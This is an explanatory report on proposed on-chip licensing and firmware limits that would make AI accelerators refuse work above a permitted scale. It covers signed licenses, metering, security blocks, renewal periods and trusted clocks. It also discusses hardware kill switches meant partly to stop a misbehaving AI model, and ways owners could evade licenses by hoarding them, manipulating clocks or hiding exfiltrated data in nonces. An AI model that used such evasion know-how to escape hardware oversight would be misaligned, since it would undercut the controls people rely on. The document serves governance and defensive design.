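# Firmware and on-chip licensing that refuse AI workloads above a permitted scale

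## What would it mean for a chip to refuse a job?

On-chip licensing and firmware limits are proposed controls that would keep an AI chip working only within limits set by an outside authority, such as its manufacturer, a government or a treaty body. A chip with such a control might stop when its permission expires, exchange data with only a certain number of other chips, or halt a computation that has grown too large. The main purposes are to enforce US export controls on chips that have already left the country and to let states hold each other to some future agreement on AI training. *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), an early report from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, covers both. No company sells an AI chip that enforces this kind of limit for AI governance.

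A chip "refuses" a job when a small circuit or piece of code runs a check, such as whether a signature is valid or a counter has reached zero, and the check fails. The circuit or code then withholds something the rest of the chip needs, such as a working network link or part of its logic. Most of the difficulty concerns what the check can measure, who controls its settings, and whether the chip's owner can get around it.

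### From one chip to a cluster

An accelerator, or AI chip, is a processor designed for the arithmetic that dominates AI, mostly multiplying large grids of numbers. Nvidia's data center GPUs are the best-known examples. Engineers count this work in floating-point operations, or FLOP, each of which is a single addition or multiplication of two numbers with fractional parts. Nvidia's H100, a 2022 chip that much of the governance literature uses as its reference point, can perform roughly 10^15 FLOP per second in a number format common in training.

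That is far too little to train a leading model in a reasonable time, so developers divide the work among many chips. Each chip handles a share of the data or a slice of the model. The chips then exchange their results, update the model and repeat the process for weeks. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) calls fast communication between chips a key requirement for training state-of-the-art systems, and gives more than 100,000 H100s as an example of the scale at which leading developers train.

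The links in such a cluster vary widely in speed. Inside a server (or, in newer designs, a whole rack), short direct connections join the chips. Nvidia's NVLink gives each H100 up to 900 gigabytes per second in total, or 450 each way. Between racks, the data passes through network cards, cables and switches. A common arrangement gives each H100 a port of 400 gigabits per second, or 50 gigabytes per second each way, about a ninth of the NVLink rate. Engineers therefore try to keep the heaviest exchanges inside the server or rack. The links are attractive to a regulator because a chip's link hardware can register which other chips it is exchanging data with, even if nothing on the chip can determine what the model is for.

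### Firmware, signatures and secure boot

Firmware is the low-level code that starts a chip and manages its power, memory and links. It sits beneath the operating system and the user's programs, and a manufacturer can usually replace it after sale. This makes it a good place for a limit on AI training, which would need to change often because training runs are growing quickly. O'Gara and colleagues estimate that the computation used in the largest runs has grown more than fourfold a year over the last decade. A limit in fixed wiring would be harder to alter and would soon be out of date. The drawback of using firmware is that anyone who can issue it can also change the limit.

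Digital signatures determine who that is. The manufacturer keeps a secret number, the signing key, and places a matching public key on every chip. It uses the signing key to compute a short string, called a signature, from a file. Anyone with the public key can confirm that the signature fits the file, but producing a valid signature without the signing key is infeasible, and changing a single bit of the file makes the check fail. In most of the proposals, an operating license is a short message, signed in the same way, that allows a particular chip to run for a set time or do a set amount of work.

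Secure boot checks signatures when a chip powers on. The chip first runs a small program that the manufacturer has fixed in the silicon and that nobody can rewrite. This program starts the first piece of firmware only if the firmware's signature is valid. That firmware then checks the next piece in the same way, and so on. The H100 already does this. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026), a survey of 20 proposed and existing mechanisms, describes keys fused onto the chip at manufacture, secure boot that verifies signed firmware, and attestation, meaning a signed statement from the chip about its identity, firmware and settings.

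A signature shows where firmware came from, but not whether it is still safe. Suppose version 3 has a flaw that lets an owner switch off a limit, and version 4 repairs it. Version 3 would still have a valid signature, so the owner could reinstall it. Rollback protection prevents this. The chip stores the lowest acceptable version number in memory that can only count upward, often a row of microscopic fuses that each blow once, and the boot program rejects anything older. The architecture CNAS sketched depends on a property like this, since its security module would force users to move to a repaired version.

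### How large is a training run?

The usual measure of a training run is the total number of operations that go into it:

training compute (FLOP) = number of chips × peak FLOP per second per chip × utilization × seconds

Utilization is the fraction of peak speed that the chips actually reach. It stays well below 1 because chips spend part of their time waiting for data from memory or from each other. Take 1,000 chips with a peak of 10^15 FLOP per second, running at 40% utilization for 30 days, which is 2,592,000 seconds:

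1,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 2,592,000 ≈ 1.04 × 10^24 FLOP

For comparison, the EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. A US executive order of October 2023, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, required developers to report models above 10^26. At the same utilization, the 1,000 chips in the example would need about 289 days to reach the European threshold. Ten thousand chips would need 29 days, and 100,000 about three. A developer can do the same amount of training with fewer chips by running them longer, so a rule that limits only the number of chips or only the training time does not limit the size of the run.

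### Three kinds of refusal

The proposals differ in which part of that formula they act on.

In a licensing scheme, the chip will not run without a valid license. In the CNAS version, a security module on the chip blocks it from operating unless its firmware is up to date, along with its license if it needs one. According to Ansari, a report from the research institute RAND proposed cutting the chip to 1% of its computing performance when the license expires, instead of stopping it entirely. A license of this type limits how long one chip runs or how many operations it performs, regardless of what the operations are for. To stop large training runs, an authority would have to use other evidence to identify who was conducting them, then refuse to renew their licenses.

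A connection limit restricts how many chips can work together efficiently. Each chip would exchange data at high speed only with a permitted group, such as the "fixed set" in RAND's report, and at low speed or not at all with everything else. Ansari cites a proposed figure of less than 1 gigabyte per second outside the group, a fiftieth of what the network port described above carries each way. Small jobs would run normally. The limit is meant to make a large job spread over many groups spend so long waiting for data that nobody would attempt it. But it doesn't restrict how long a job runs, so a permitted group of 1,000 chips could still pass 10^25 FLOP if its owner ran it for most of a year.

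Under a per-run cap, the chips would stop, or would need fresh approval, once a single training run had used a set amount of computation. This is the closest match to what laws such as the EU AI Act try to regulate, but it also requires the most from the hardware. A counter on a chip can record only that chip's operations, while a training run is spread over thousands of chips, and its developer can save it, pause it and resume it somewhere else. The system would have to add up the counts from every chip involved, carry the total across interruptions and avoid counting the same work twice. The most developed attempt at this is flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or flexHEGs, which would place a separate trusted processor beside the AI chip to apply updatable rules.

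All three differ from a stock ceiling, which limits how many AI chips, or how much total capacity, a country, a company or the world may hold. Under a ceiling of 100,000 chips like those in the example, the holder could still put every chip into one run, which would reach about 3 × 10^26 FLOP in 90 days. Adding a per-run cap of 10^25 FLOP would rule out that run, but the same chips could still complete about 31 runs within the cap in those 90 days. Without the ceiling, the cap would not limit the number of runs. Export controls work as a rough and leaky stock ceiling on the countries they target. *Nvidia export compliance push aims to 'protect American technology'* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Nvidia now wants Congress and the administration to decide which chips may go to countries of concern and in what numbers.

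### Where the idea came from

The proposals responded to problems with US export controls. In October 2022 the US Commerce Department restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China, and it tightened the rules a year later. According to CNAS's *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024), officials had no reliable way to know who held a chip after export, so the rules also restricted harmless buyers, while a smuggler could set up a shell company for a few thousand dollars. In one reported case, a smuggler installed 2,400 chips in a Malaysian data center to fool inspectors and then shipped them to China. Alongside the 2023 rules, the department asked for ideas for hardware that could "limit training of large dual-use AI foundation models with capabilities of concern", and suggested that such chips might be exempt from the controls. In January 2024, a RAND report described the license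 that throttles a chip when it expires and the fixed set, and a CNAS report proposed the security module and a staged path toward it. That August, Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2024), in *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, extended the idea to rules that could change after a chip left the factory, with international agreements in mind. US export policy has since shifted back and forth. The Institute for Security and Technology's memo *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) records that in January 2026 the department formally opened the way for sales of Nvidia's H200 to China. By December, congressional leaders had agreed on a bill to bar sales of the newer Blackwell generation for at least 18 months.

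### What exists today

Many of the parts are already on the market. Besides secure boot and attestation, the H100 has counters that track its operations, memory accesses and traffic over its links. Intel has sold Intel On Demand, which unlocks features of its processors, showing that a chip's functions can depend on a purchased permission. No one has combined these parts into an AI chip that refuses work above a permitted scale. The table lists each kind of refusal with the closest existing technology and Ansari's readiness rating for the underlying mechanism. "Requires R&D" means the mechanism is plausible but has no working prototype, and "speculative" means it is a concept with no clear way to build it.

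| Kind of refusal | What would trigger it | Nearest thing in use | Ansari's rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| No license, no operation | A missing or expired license | Intel On Demand | Requires R&D |
| Connection limit | Fast traffic to a chip outside the permitted group | NVLink, which joins chips in a server but enforces no policy limit | Speculative |
| Per-run cap | A run's total passing the cap | Performance counters on the H100 | Requires R&D (for metering on the chip) |

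These ratings are one researcher's reading of the literature, and Ansari took the more cautious view where sources disagreed. Caution is reasonable for the counters, for example, because they were designed for debugging and firmware can access them. Their counts would be weak evidence if the chip's owner were determined to falsify them.

The monitoring software Nvidia has put into service reports on chips but does not stop them from running jobs. In December 2025 Nvidia described it as optional software that would let data center operators monitor their GPUs but could not change how the chips were configured. The company added that its GPUs contain no hardware tracking technology, kill switches or backdoors. The service, now called Fleet Intelligence, uses Nvidia's attestation system to confirm a GPU's integrity. On 30 November 2026 Nvidia made it mandatory for cloud providers outside the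 US that rent out its chips, and Stanciuc reports that it covers more than 100,000 data center GPUs. The Chip Security Act, which is not yet law, would also require reporting rather than refusal, in the form of location tracking or inventory monitoring for exported chips, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026).

How soon a chip that refuses work could be ready depends on who is trying to defeat it. CNAS thought that an early operating license could reach exported chips through a firmware update in the short term, as an extra precaution. But commercial security features do not usually have to withstand a well-funded attacker with physical access to the chip. CNAS estimated that leading firms would need between 18 months and four years to develop hardware that could. Ansari, drawing on an estimate by Onni Aarne and colleagues, adds four years before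 enough of the chips in use would have the feature.

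## How does a chip license work, step by step?

A licensed chip stops by itself when its allowance runs out, and it needs a new signed message to continue. An owner who wants to keep a chip running could block a remote command to stop, because the owner controls every cable into the chip and can unplug the machine from the internet or filter the command out. With a licensed chip, cutting the connection blocks the renewal instead. For this reason, *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025), by the engineer James Petrie and three colleagues, calls this kind of license the only reliable remote off-switch.

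Forzani's Princeton undergraduate thesis, *Hardware-Enforced AI Kill-Switch via Trusted Monitor* (2026), took the opposite approach. Forzani designed a circuit that disables or slows a GPU when a secret 64-byte trigger arrives. The circuit monitors data on its way to memory, checks the trigger against a key stored on the chip and rejects repeated triggers. A stop command is reasonable here because the circuit guards against a misbehaving AI model, which cannot observe the circuit. Forzani also tried hiding the trigger in ordinary-looking sentences, but a statistical test of how predictable the text was could pick them out, and an owner could use the same test to block them.

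The authority can only decline to renew a license. Unlike with a stop command, the chip therefore keeps running until it has used up the allowance it already holds.

### The license and the checks

In *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using a Firmware-Based Design*, Petrie (2024) describes the simplest version he could devise, intended for existing chips through a firmware update. A regulator signs a small license file containing one chip's ID, a serial number for the license, and the number of clock cycles the chip may run. A clock cycle is one tick of the signal that keeps a chip's circuits in step.

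Petrie's example license allows 10^15 cycles. At 1.7 GHz, or 1.7 billion cycles a second, a typical speed for a data center GPU, it lasts about a week:

10^15 cycles ÷ (1.7 × 10^9 cycles per second) ≈ 588,000 seconds ≈ 6.8 days

The chip would use the license as follows:

1. At power-on, secure boot checks the manufacturer's signature on the firmware. The firmware contains the regulator's public key, so nobody can substitute another key without breaking the manufacturer's signature.
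2. The firmware looks in the chip's permanent memory for an unused license. The device ID must match the chip, and the license ID must be higher than that of any license the chip has used before. The allowance must be a sensible number (not negative, for instance), and the regulator's signature must be valid.
3. If no license passes, the chip sends an error message asking for more and does no computation.
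4. If a license passes, the firmware permanently records its ID, so that the same file will not work twice, and adds its cycles to a meter. The chip then runs normally.
5. The meter falls as the clock ticks. When it reaches zero, the chip halts and returns to step 2.

An owner could store several licenses in advance so that step 5 doesn't interrupt a job. The owner loses any allowance left on the meter when the chip is switched off, because this minimal design has no secure place to save a changing number.

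The owner's work would be mostly administrative. The owner would collect the device IDs and send them to the regulator, which Petrie thought could be as simple as sending an email. The chips do not need an internet connection. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) points out that someone could carry the licenses into a closed data center on a physical drive. Petrie would not let the manufacturer decide who gets a license, since it might approve a doubtful customer to avoid bad publicity, but he would let it distribute approved licenses from its existing servers.

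A license doesn't depend on what the chip is running, so the regulator has to judge the owner's behavior before signing it. CNAS envisioned refusing a license if someone acquired the chip in breach of an export agreement or if the user would not take part in a legally required check. The 2025 report on international agreements would also let a regulator set conditions for each renewal, such as providing a record of the chip's activity or proof of its location.

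### What should the meter count?

RAND's report divides any licensing scheme into a license, a meter, and a "throttling action" that takes effect when the license runs out. The report lists what the meter could measure, including arithmetic operations, clock cycles, energy, and data moved to memory or to other chips. O'Gara and colleagues reproduce this list.

Petrie chose clock cycles because he wanted to switch whole chips on or off, without controlling what they did while running. Every AI chip can count cycles, and the count roughly tracks hours of use, which keeps the rule simple. Chips also tend to have several clocks, so firmware could compare them to detect tampering.

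Limiting a chip's cycles also limits the work it can do. A chip with a peak of 10^15 FLOP per second at 1.7 GHz performs at most about 590,000 FLOP per cycle. Petrie's example license therefore allows no more than 5.9 × 10^20 FLOP, or about 2.4 × 10^20 at 40% utilization. Slowing the clock would make the license last longer but not raise that maximum. At that utilization, a training run of 10^25 FLOP, the European threshold, would use up about 42,500 such licenses. A developer with 1,000 chips would need about 42 renewals for each chip, and one with 10,000 chips would need four or five. Either pattern of renewals would look like ordinary use unless the regulator asked how the chips were working together.

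A meter that counted FLOP would come closer to what the laws measure. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), a proposal for an international "pause button" on AI development, gives each chip a budget in FLOP. This budget would run down only when the chip does arithmetic, whereas a cycle meter also runs down while the chip waits for data. But FLOP are harder to count completely, because chips have separate circuits for floating-point numbers and for integers, and AI models can use both. A license that metered only the floating-point circuits would miss work done in integers.

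Elapsed time is the easiest unit to explain to a buyer or a court. In a 2025 talk, *Regulation of Frontier Models, Confidential Computing & AI Alignment*, US Congressman Bill Foster proposed time-limited licenses as a defense against smuggling. A license with an expiry date would lapse whether or not the owner used the chip, so hoarding licenses would gain little, whereas a cycle license keeps its full value until someone loads it. However, the chip needs a reliable source for the date, even after months without power, because an owner who can feed it a false date can keep using an expired license.

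Some of RAND's other metering units would make the license more selective. An allowance for traffic between chips, for example, would run down quickly in a large training job and hardly at all in a job that fits on one chip. O'Gara and colleagues see value in metering several things at once. This is partly because an attacker would have to falsify all the measurements consistently, and partly because the inputs that matter most to AI development may change.

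### Stopping the chip or slowing it down

In Petrie's design, an unlicensed chip does no computation. RAND's version cuts the chip to 1% of its computing performance, so an owner whose renewal is late could still run tests or save unfinished work.

For a small group of smuggled chips, the two penalties are almost equivalent. At 1% speed, the 30-day training run on 1,000 chips from the earlier example would take 3,000 days, or more than eight years. The difference matters for a very large owner, because 100,000 expired chips would have the same combined speed as 1,000 licensed ones and could in principle finish that run in a month. The electricity bill would be enormous, but a government that had fallen out with the licensing authority might pay it.

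Slowing a chip can also disrupt a job almost as much as stopping it. The chips in a training run regularly wait for one another's results, so a single chip running at 1% speed would hold up the rest until the operator removed it. Whether the penalty was slowing or stopping, an owner would want to renew all the licenses in a cluster before any of them expired.

A chip without a current license could keep working in a limited way. O'Gara and colleagues note that a chip could restrict only one function, such as memory transfers. The 2025 flexHEG report suggests a baseline ruleset, a set of safe uses that the chip would always allow, even without a current license. This ruleset would disrupt owners less than a complete halt, but the chip would have to distinguish permitted uses from others, which Petrie's cycle counter cannot do.

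The penalty works only if the chip applies it reliably. Petrie warned that an owner might find a way to run jobs without triggering the comparison between the meter and the allowance. He suggested tying that comparison to an operation that the chip must perform often and that is hard to disable. The halt itself is the most important step of the scheme and the least developed part of the 2024 design. Petrie offered no general defense for it, saying that the defense would depend on the implementation.

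### Does the H100 have the necessary parts?

Petrie listed five security features and rated how much each one mattered. The last column sets them against what is public about the H100.

| Feature | Why the license needs it | Petrie's rating | Evidence for the H100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firmware verification and rollback protection | Stops the owner from loading altered firmware, or an old version without the license check | High | Nvidia's product brief describes both |
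| Permanent memory that the owner cannot easily change | Stores the chip's ID and a record of used licenses | High, unless the chip requests a new license at each start | Rollback protection implies some, but the free space is unknown |
| Attestation of the firmware version and license use | Shows the regulator that the update is in place and that the owner is not hoarding licenses | Medium | The H100 supports attestation, but Petrie could not tell whether it covers the minimum firmware version |
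| More than one usage meter | Makes a false reading easier to detect | Medium | The chip has several performance counters |
| Tamper evidence or tamper-proofing | Reveals physical attacks at an inspection, or destroys the chip during one | Medium | The passage Petrie cites does not mention either |

The evidence for the two most important features is a short passage in Nvidia's March 2024 product brief for one version of the H100. According to the brief, a device called the CEC checks the GPU's firmware before letting the GPU boot, with "code authentication, rollback protection and key revocation". Petrie inferred that the hardware must contain secure permanent memory, since rollback protection requires it.

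The inference is sound but covers only part of what a license requires. A boot check happens only once each time the chip starts, but a licensed chip must also keep a growing record of used licenses and stop in the middle of a job when the meter reaches zero. Petrie guessed that a chip might have tens or hundreds of unused bits in its fuses for that record, which would limit the number of licenses it could accept in its lifetime. The brief describes the CEC as separate from the GPU whose firmware it checks, so it is unclear whether firmware running on the GPU could use the CEC's memory.

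### Has anyone built one?

In 2024 Petrie estimated that a firmware-only proof of concept would take about three months and a sturdier version about six. In the best case, he thought, the firmware could reach both new chips and chips already sold within a year. He expected the work to be simpler than the cryptocurrency mining limits Nvidia added to some of its gaming cards in 2021, because a license check does not need to recognize what kind of program is running. He called the estimate rough because it depended on chip design details that manufacturers do not publish. To get owners of existing chips to install the update, he suggested requiring it by law, or making warranties and easier export approvals depend on it.

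No chipmaker has announced such firmware. In December 2025, Nvidia denied that its GPUs have kill switches or any other feature that would let the company or a remote actor disable them, according to Free Malaysia Today's *Nvidia builds location verification tech that could help fight chip smuggling* (2025). Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026), a September survey of ways to shut down AI systems, still described the CNAS operating license as a proposal.

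In one partial attempt, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns for strict limits on advanced AI, worked with the startup Mithril Security on a demonstration in which the owner of an AI model leases it to a borrower. The borrower runs the model on its own machines, but the owner receives trustworthy usage readings and can shut the model down. The institute's *Exploration of secure hardware solutions for safe AI deployment* (2023) explains that the demonstration ran on ordinary Intel processors, was not necessarily ready for deployment and needed defenses against some hardware attacks. The system controlled only the leased model, so the borrower could have used the same processors for anything else.

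In *FLI's President and CEO on Trump's support for an AI 'kill switch'* (2026), the institute's president, Anthony Aguirre, later made the larger claim that it had prototyped the ability to control and shut down AI models at the hardware level. The statement does not describe the device, the chip or any test. Petrie now leads the institute's work on compute security, and the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's profile *James Petrie* lists building hardware off-switches for AI accelerators among his current projects.

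In a thesis, Forzani implemented the stop circuit in the design code of two GPUs, TinyGPU and VortexGPU, and confirmed that it accepted genuine triggers and rejected repeated ones. Checking a trigger took about 1,376 clock cycles, less than a millionth of a second at 1.7 GHz, and the cryptographic part would occupy less than a millionth of a GPU's area. This is good evidence that the authentication logic is small and fast, but weak evidence for Petrie's forecast, which concerned firmware on commercial chips. Because of secure boot, only a chipmaker could properly test that forecast.

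### Thousands of locks on one chip

The basic weakness of the firmware design is that an attacker who defeats one check can use the whole chip. Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, proposed building thousands of separate checks into the silicon of future chips. Each would be a small circuit, called a security block, that controls a simple piece of logic the chip needs. One block might perform an addition, while another might direct packets of data, sending a packet left if its address begins with 0 and right if it begins with 1.

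Each block starts with a usage allowance of zero when the chip powers on. It generates a nonce (a fresh random number), which other circuits on the chip pass to the outside authority, probably through the owner. The authority signs a license valid only for that nonce. The block checks the signature and adds a set amount to its allowance. It then subtracts one for each operation it performs, and at zero it stops performing them. Because the allowance is measured in operations rather than the clock cycles counted in the 2024 design, an idle block keeps its allowance.

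An old license cannot be reused because the block generates a new nonce for each renewal. Petrie estimated that a new 128-bit nonce would have about a 10^-25 chance of matching any earlier license, even after five years of twice-daily renewals on a million chips. The authority's public key is built into the block's fixed wiring, and in the main version of the design the chip stores no secret that an attacker could extract and use to sign licenses. The owner can see all the traffic between the blocks and the authority but cannot use it to forge an approval.

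The design relies on the large number of blocks in each chip for its security. To unlock a chip, an attacker would have to disable a great many blocks while leaving the logic they control intact, since a chip that adds wrongly or misdirects data is useless. Petrie says in one place that the attacker must defeat every block and in another that they must defeat most of them, and the first is much harder. Suppose an attack on a single block succeeds 99.9% of the time, independently of the others. If the chip needs all of its 10,000 blocks, the chance of unlocking it is 0.999^10,000, or about 1 in 22,000. If it can work without 30 of them, the attack will almost always succeed.

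The number of dead blocks a chip could tolerate depends on its layout. Chipmakers routinely sell processors with a few faulty sections switched off, so an attacker might be able to give up some sections and use the rest. Petrie considers a related attack, in which the owner runs jobs only on parts of the chip that no block controls. He proposes auditing the layout and making sure that several blocks control every path.

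The calculation also assumes that the blocks fail independently. If they were all identical, one flaw could open all of them at once. Petrie would therefore mix several designs on the same chip. Some would replace the random number with a block ID and a counter, and some would use a different kind of cryptography, in case quantum computers break the first kind. A few would use no cryptography and instead compare the license with a long string of secret bits that the factory stored in the block. The last two kinds do keep secrets on the chip, so Petrie would give each block its own secret. Ansari agrees that redundancy is the strength of this approach but points out that the blocks lie exposed across the chip, with no single tamper-proof boundary around them.

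The blocks would take up little space. Most of each one is the circuit that checks signatures, which needs about 9,000 logic gates. At four transistors per gate, and with a small addition for the random number generator and the controlled logic, Petrie arrives at roughly 40,000 transistors per block. An H100 has 80 billion:

10,000 blocks × 40,000 transistors = 4 × 10^8 transistors, and 4 × 10^8 ÷ (8 × 10^10) = 0.5%

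The blocks would take up only half a percent of the chip's area, but placing thousands of them among its fastest circuits would complicate the layout and add engineering work. A faulty block could shut out a legitimate user. The leading chip designers would also have to cooperate.

Renewals would also require sending data out of the data center, which operators of isolated facilities try to prevent. Petrie estimates that the nonces total about 10 kilobytes. With one 16-byte nonce per block, that is enough for around 600 blocks. A chip with 10,000 blocks would have to send 160 kilobytes for every full renewal.

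## How often must a license be renewed, and can a chip keep time offline?

If a license lasts one day, an authority can stop a chip within a day of refusing to renew it. But any fault that delays renewals by more than a day also stops the chips of owners who have done nothing wrong. A three-month license makes such faults almost harmless, but it gives an owner who has broken the rules up to three more months of computing.

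How much computing that amounts to depends on the size of the cluster. In 30 days, 100,000 chips with a peak of 10^15 FLOP per second and 40% utilization can perform:

100,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 2,592,000 seconds ≈ 1.04 × 10^26 FLOP

That is ten times the European threshold for systemic risk. If the authority discovered a forbidden training run the day after issuing 30-day licenses, it could not use the licenses to prevent a run of about that size. If it discovered the run at a random time, the owner's license would have 15 days left on average.

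The slack also grows as clusters become more powerful. The largest training runs grow fourfold each year. If all of that growth came from more powerful clusters, an authority that wanted to keep the slack at 10^26 FLOP would have to shorten a 30-day license to about a week after one year and about two days after two.

### From half a day to three months

The license renewal periods in the literature vary by a factor of about 180. The last column of the table applies each period to the same 100,000 chips.

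| Scheme | Period | Most the cluster could do in that time |
|---|---|---|
| Petrie's security blocks, main version | Half a day | 1.7 × 10^24 FLOP |
| Petrie's security blocks with a license counter | 1 day | 3.5 × 10^24 FLOP |
| Petrie's firmware license | About 7 days of running | 2.4 × 10^25 FLOP |
| Petrie's security blocks without cryptography | 1 month | 1.0 × 10^26 FLOP |
| FlexHEG firmware updates | 3 months | 3.1 × 10^26 FLOP |

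None of these figures comes from a study of how often a license should be renewed. For example, Petrie used a renewal period of half a day to check that nonces would not repeat, and one of a day to estimate how much memory a block would need. O'Gara and colleagues list the size of the allowance as an open question.

How often a license must be renewed probably depends on its purpose. Renewal every three months would be enough to deny buyers most of the use of a smuggled chip. O'Gara and colleagues assume that an AI chip has a useful life of around three years, so a smuggled chip that stopped after three months would have worked for about 8% of that time. An authority trying to halt a dangerous training run would need licenses that last only days.

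*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* gives three months only as an example of how often a chip might have to install new firmware, and the authority could shorten or lengthen that interval. Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, describe how a license could enforce it. Each license would name the oldest firmware version it accepts, and the chip would stop if its firmware was older than that or if it had run too long without a license. Petrie and Aarne point out that an owner with a three-month license could ignore a new update for that long. The same delay would apply to an update that shortened the interval, so an authority would have to shorten it before an emergency.

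Owners would also want some margin in case renewal fails. Petrie suggests making licenses valid for days, so that an owner who loses the normal connection has time to restore it or to send the messages by satellite or on a physical drive. A longer margin is common for the certificates that internet-connected devices use to prove their identity. *Atlas* (2026), a system for managing such certificates, gives each device a 90-day certificate and starts renewing it 30 days before it expires. On that schedule, a licensed chip would normally have between 30 and 90 days left on its license. It could keep working through a month-long outage, but a refusal to renew would also have no effect for at least a month.

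### Renewing licenses at an isolated site

Some data centers are air-gapped, with no connection to outside networks, to protect model weights and other secrets. Staff would carry the chips' license requests out on a drive, bring the signed licenses back the same way, and distribute them over the site's internal network.

Cisco, which makes network equipment, already offers a fully offline licensing option in which customers copy and paste codes between the device and Cisco's website. Nobody could do that by hand for 100,000 chips every day, but software inside the data center could gather the license requests into one file.

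Getting licenses into a secure site is easier than getting information out. Petrie and Aarne suggest a data diode, a link that physically allows data to flow in only one direction, so that licenses could enter automatically without letting secrets out. This would make frequent renewals much less burdensome. The diode alone would be enough for a license tied only to a chip's ID and a serial number, since the site could hand over its list of IDs once and the authority could keep signing new licenses for them.

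However, a diode cannot carry requests out, and a nonce-based design needs a new request for every renewal. At Petrie's estimate of roughly 10 kilobytes of nonces per chip, a cluster of 100,000 chips would send out about 1 gigabyte per renewal. Nonces are random numbers, and well-encrypted data also looks random, so a guard inspecting the outgoing file could not tell whether someone had hidden stolen data in it.

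The danger depends on the size of the secret. The weights of a model with a trillion parameters, at one byte each, fill 1,000 gigabytes. With daily renewals, a thief who took over the whole channel would need almost three years to extract them. With 10,000 security blocks per chip, each renewal would carry 16 gigabytes and the theft would take about two months. A typical encryption key is 32 bytes and would fit into two nonces.

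If a thief sent stolen data in place of real nonces, the affected blocks would not get valid licenses, so a large theft would stop chips unless the thief also found a way to send the real nonces. A site could make that harder by allowing each chip only one fixed-length request per period. Renewing monthly instead of daily would cut the traffic by a factor of 30, but a refusal by the authority could then take up to a month to take effect.

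### Why a chip cannot trust its own clock

Ordinary computers get the date from the internet and use a small battery-powered clock to keep it while switched off. An isolated chip checking a license's expiry date has only its own clock and whatever messages its owner passes on. The owner may be able to stop the clock by cutting its power, slow it by changing its operating conditions, or reset it to an earlier date. If the clock loses ten days, the chip cannot detect this from the clock alone.

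Software companies that sell time-limited licenses have faced this problem for decades, and their defenses are modest. Cryptolens' *Offline verification*, a guide for developers, shows how a program can accept a saved license for up to three days when it cannot reach the server. The guide warns that the age check depends on the device's clock and that an offline program will not immediately detect that the vendor has blocked the license. Microchip's *LICENSE Line*, part of the documentation for the chip company's design software, describes a license manager that checks for signs that the user has set the clock back. This check is fast and needs no connection, but it sometimes raises false alarms. An engineer can resolve a false alarm on one workstation with a phone call. In a cluster of 100,000 chips, a false alarm rate of one in 10,000 would stop ten chips at each renewal, enough to delay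 a large training job.

Some vendors supply a hardware key with a clock inside. Thales' *License Definition Input XML Templates*, part of the documentation for one such product, gives procedures for switching a key from its real-time clock to a virtual clock ("V-Clock") and for resetting the virtual clock. A chip license would need some equivalent for clocks that fail, and whoever could authorize the reset could extend any license.

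Research on confidential computing addresses a threat closer to the one a licensed chip faces. In confidential computing, a processor runs software in a protected area that the machine's owner cannot read or alter, but the owner still controls the rest of the machine. *TriHaRd* (2025), a proposal for keeping reliable time in such areas, assumes an attacker who can speed up or slow down the clock or make it jump forward or back. Bettinger, Ben Mokhtar and Simonet-Boulogne (2025), in *An Open-source Implementation and Security Analysis of Triad's TEE Trusted Time Protocol*, report that the trusted-time function of SGX, Intel's best-known version of this technology, has been deprecated since 2020. A Trusted Platform Module, a small security chip found in many computers, can supply the time instead, but its owner can configure its clock to run up to 32.5% fast or slow. At the slowest setting,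 a 30-day license would last about 44 days.

Bettinger and colleagues also tested Triad, a system in which several protected areas compare their clocks. They found that one compromised machine could make the clocks on honest machines jump far into the future, because the group follows its fastest clock. In a licensed cluster, licenses would then expire early. Comparing clocks would do little to stop an owner from slowing them, since the owner controls every machine in the cluster.

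Newer protected environments from Intel and AMD shield their time counters from the software that manages the machine. This is progress, but the owner of a licensed chip also controls its power supply and cooling, and might keep it switched off for a month.

### Four substitutes for a trusted clock

The simplest way around the problem is to count work instead of time. Petrie's firmware license does this by counting clock cycles, so an owner gains nothing by slowing the clock. However, an owner could stockpile licenses while leaving the chips idle, then use the licenses after the authority had stopped issuing them.

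If the authority signs only enough licenses for normal use, stockpiling them lets an owner postpone work until a time when the authority wants the chip to be off, but doesn't increase the total work the chip can do. To save up a month of computing, the owner has to give up a month of computing. A cloud company could hardly do that, but a government planning to leave an agreement might. Petrie proposes that the regulator issue more licenses only after receiving proof, signed by the chip, that the chip has used its earlier ones. Petrie and Aarne also suggest usage reports to catch owners who secretly save up cycles. At an air-gapped site, those reports, like the licenses, would have to cross the gap.

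A battery-backed clock would make saved licenses expire. O'Gara and colleagues outline one, more as a list of research topics than as a tested design. The clock would continually correct itself for changes in temperature and pressure, and it could delete the chip's secret keys if its sensors gave abnormal readings. Its battery would sit inside the tamper-resistant casing and would have to last through shipping, storage and restarts. They also suggest a backup inside the casing that would delete the keys if someone removed the main battery, after a delay long enough for routine maintenance. These added parts could fail, and a flat battery could destroy a legitimate owner's chip.

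The chip could also receive signed time from outside. A signed message dated 1 June proves that the date is at least 1 June, so the owner can no longer set the clock back to May. But the owner can hold back every later message. *SoK* (2025), a survey of research on trustworthy clocks, finds the same gap in systems that protect time messages on their way into a secure area. These systems prevent anyone from altering or reading a message, but not from delaying it.

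A nonce partly solves that problem, because a signed reply that includes it must be newer than the chip's request. Petrie's security blocks use nonces this way, so they don't need a calendar. But a nonce proves only that the license was new when it arrived, and an idle block keeps its allowance for as long as the power stays on. The authority can at least see every request and limit how much it grants to each chip.

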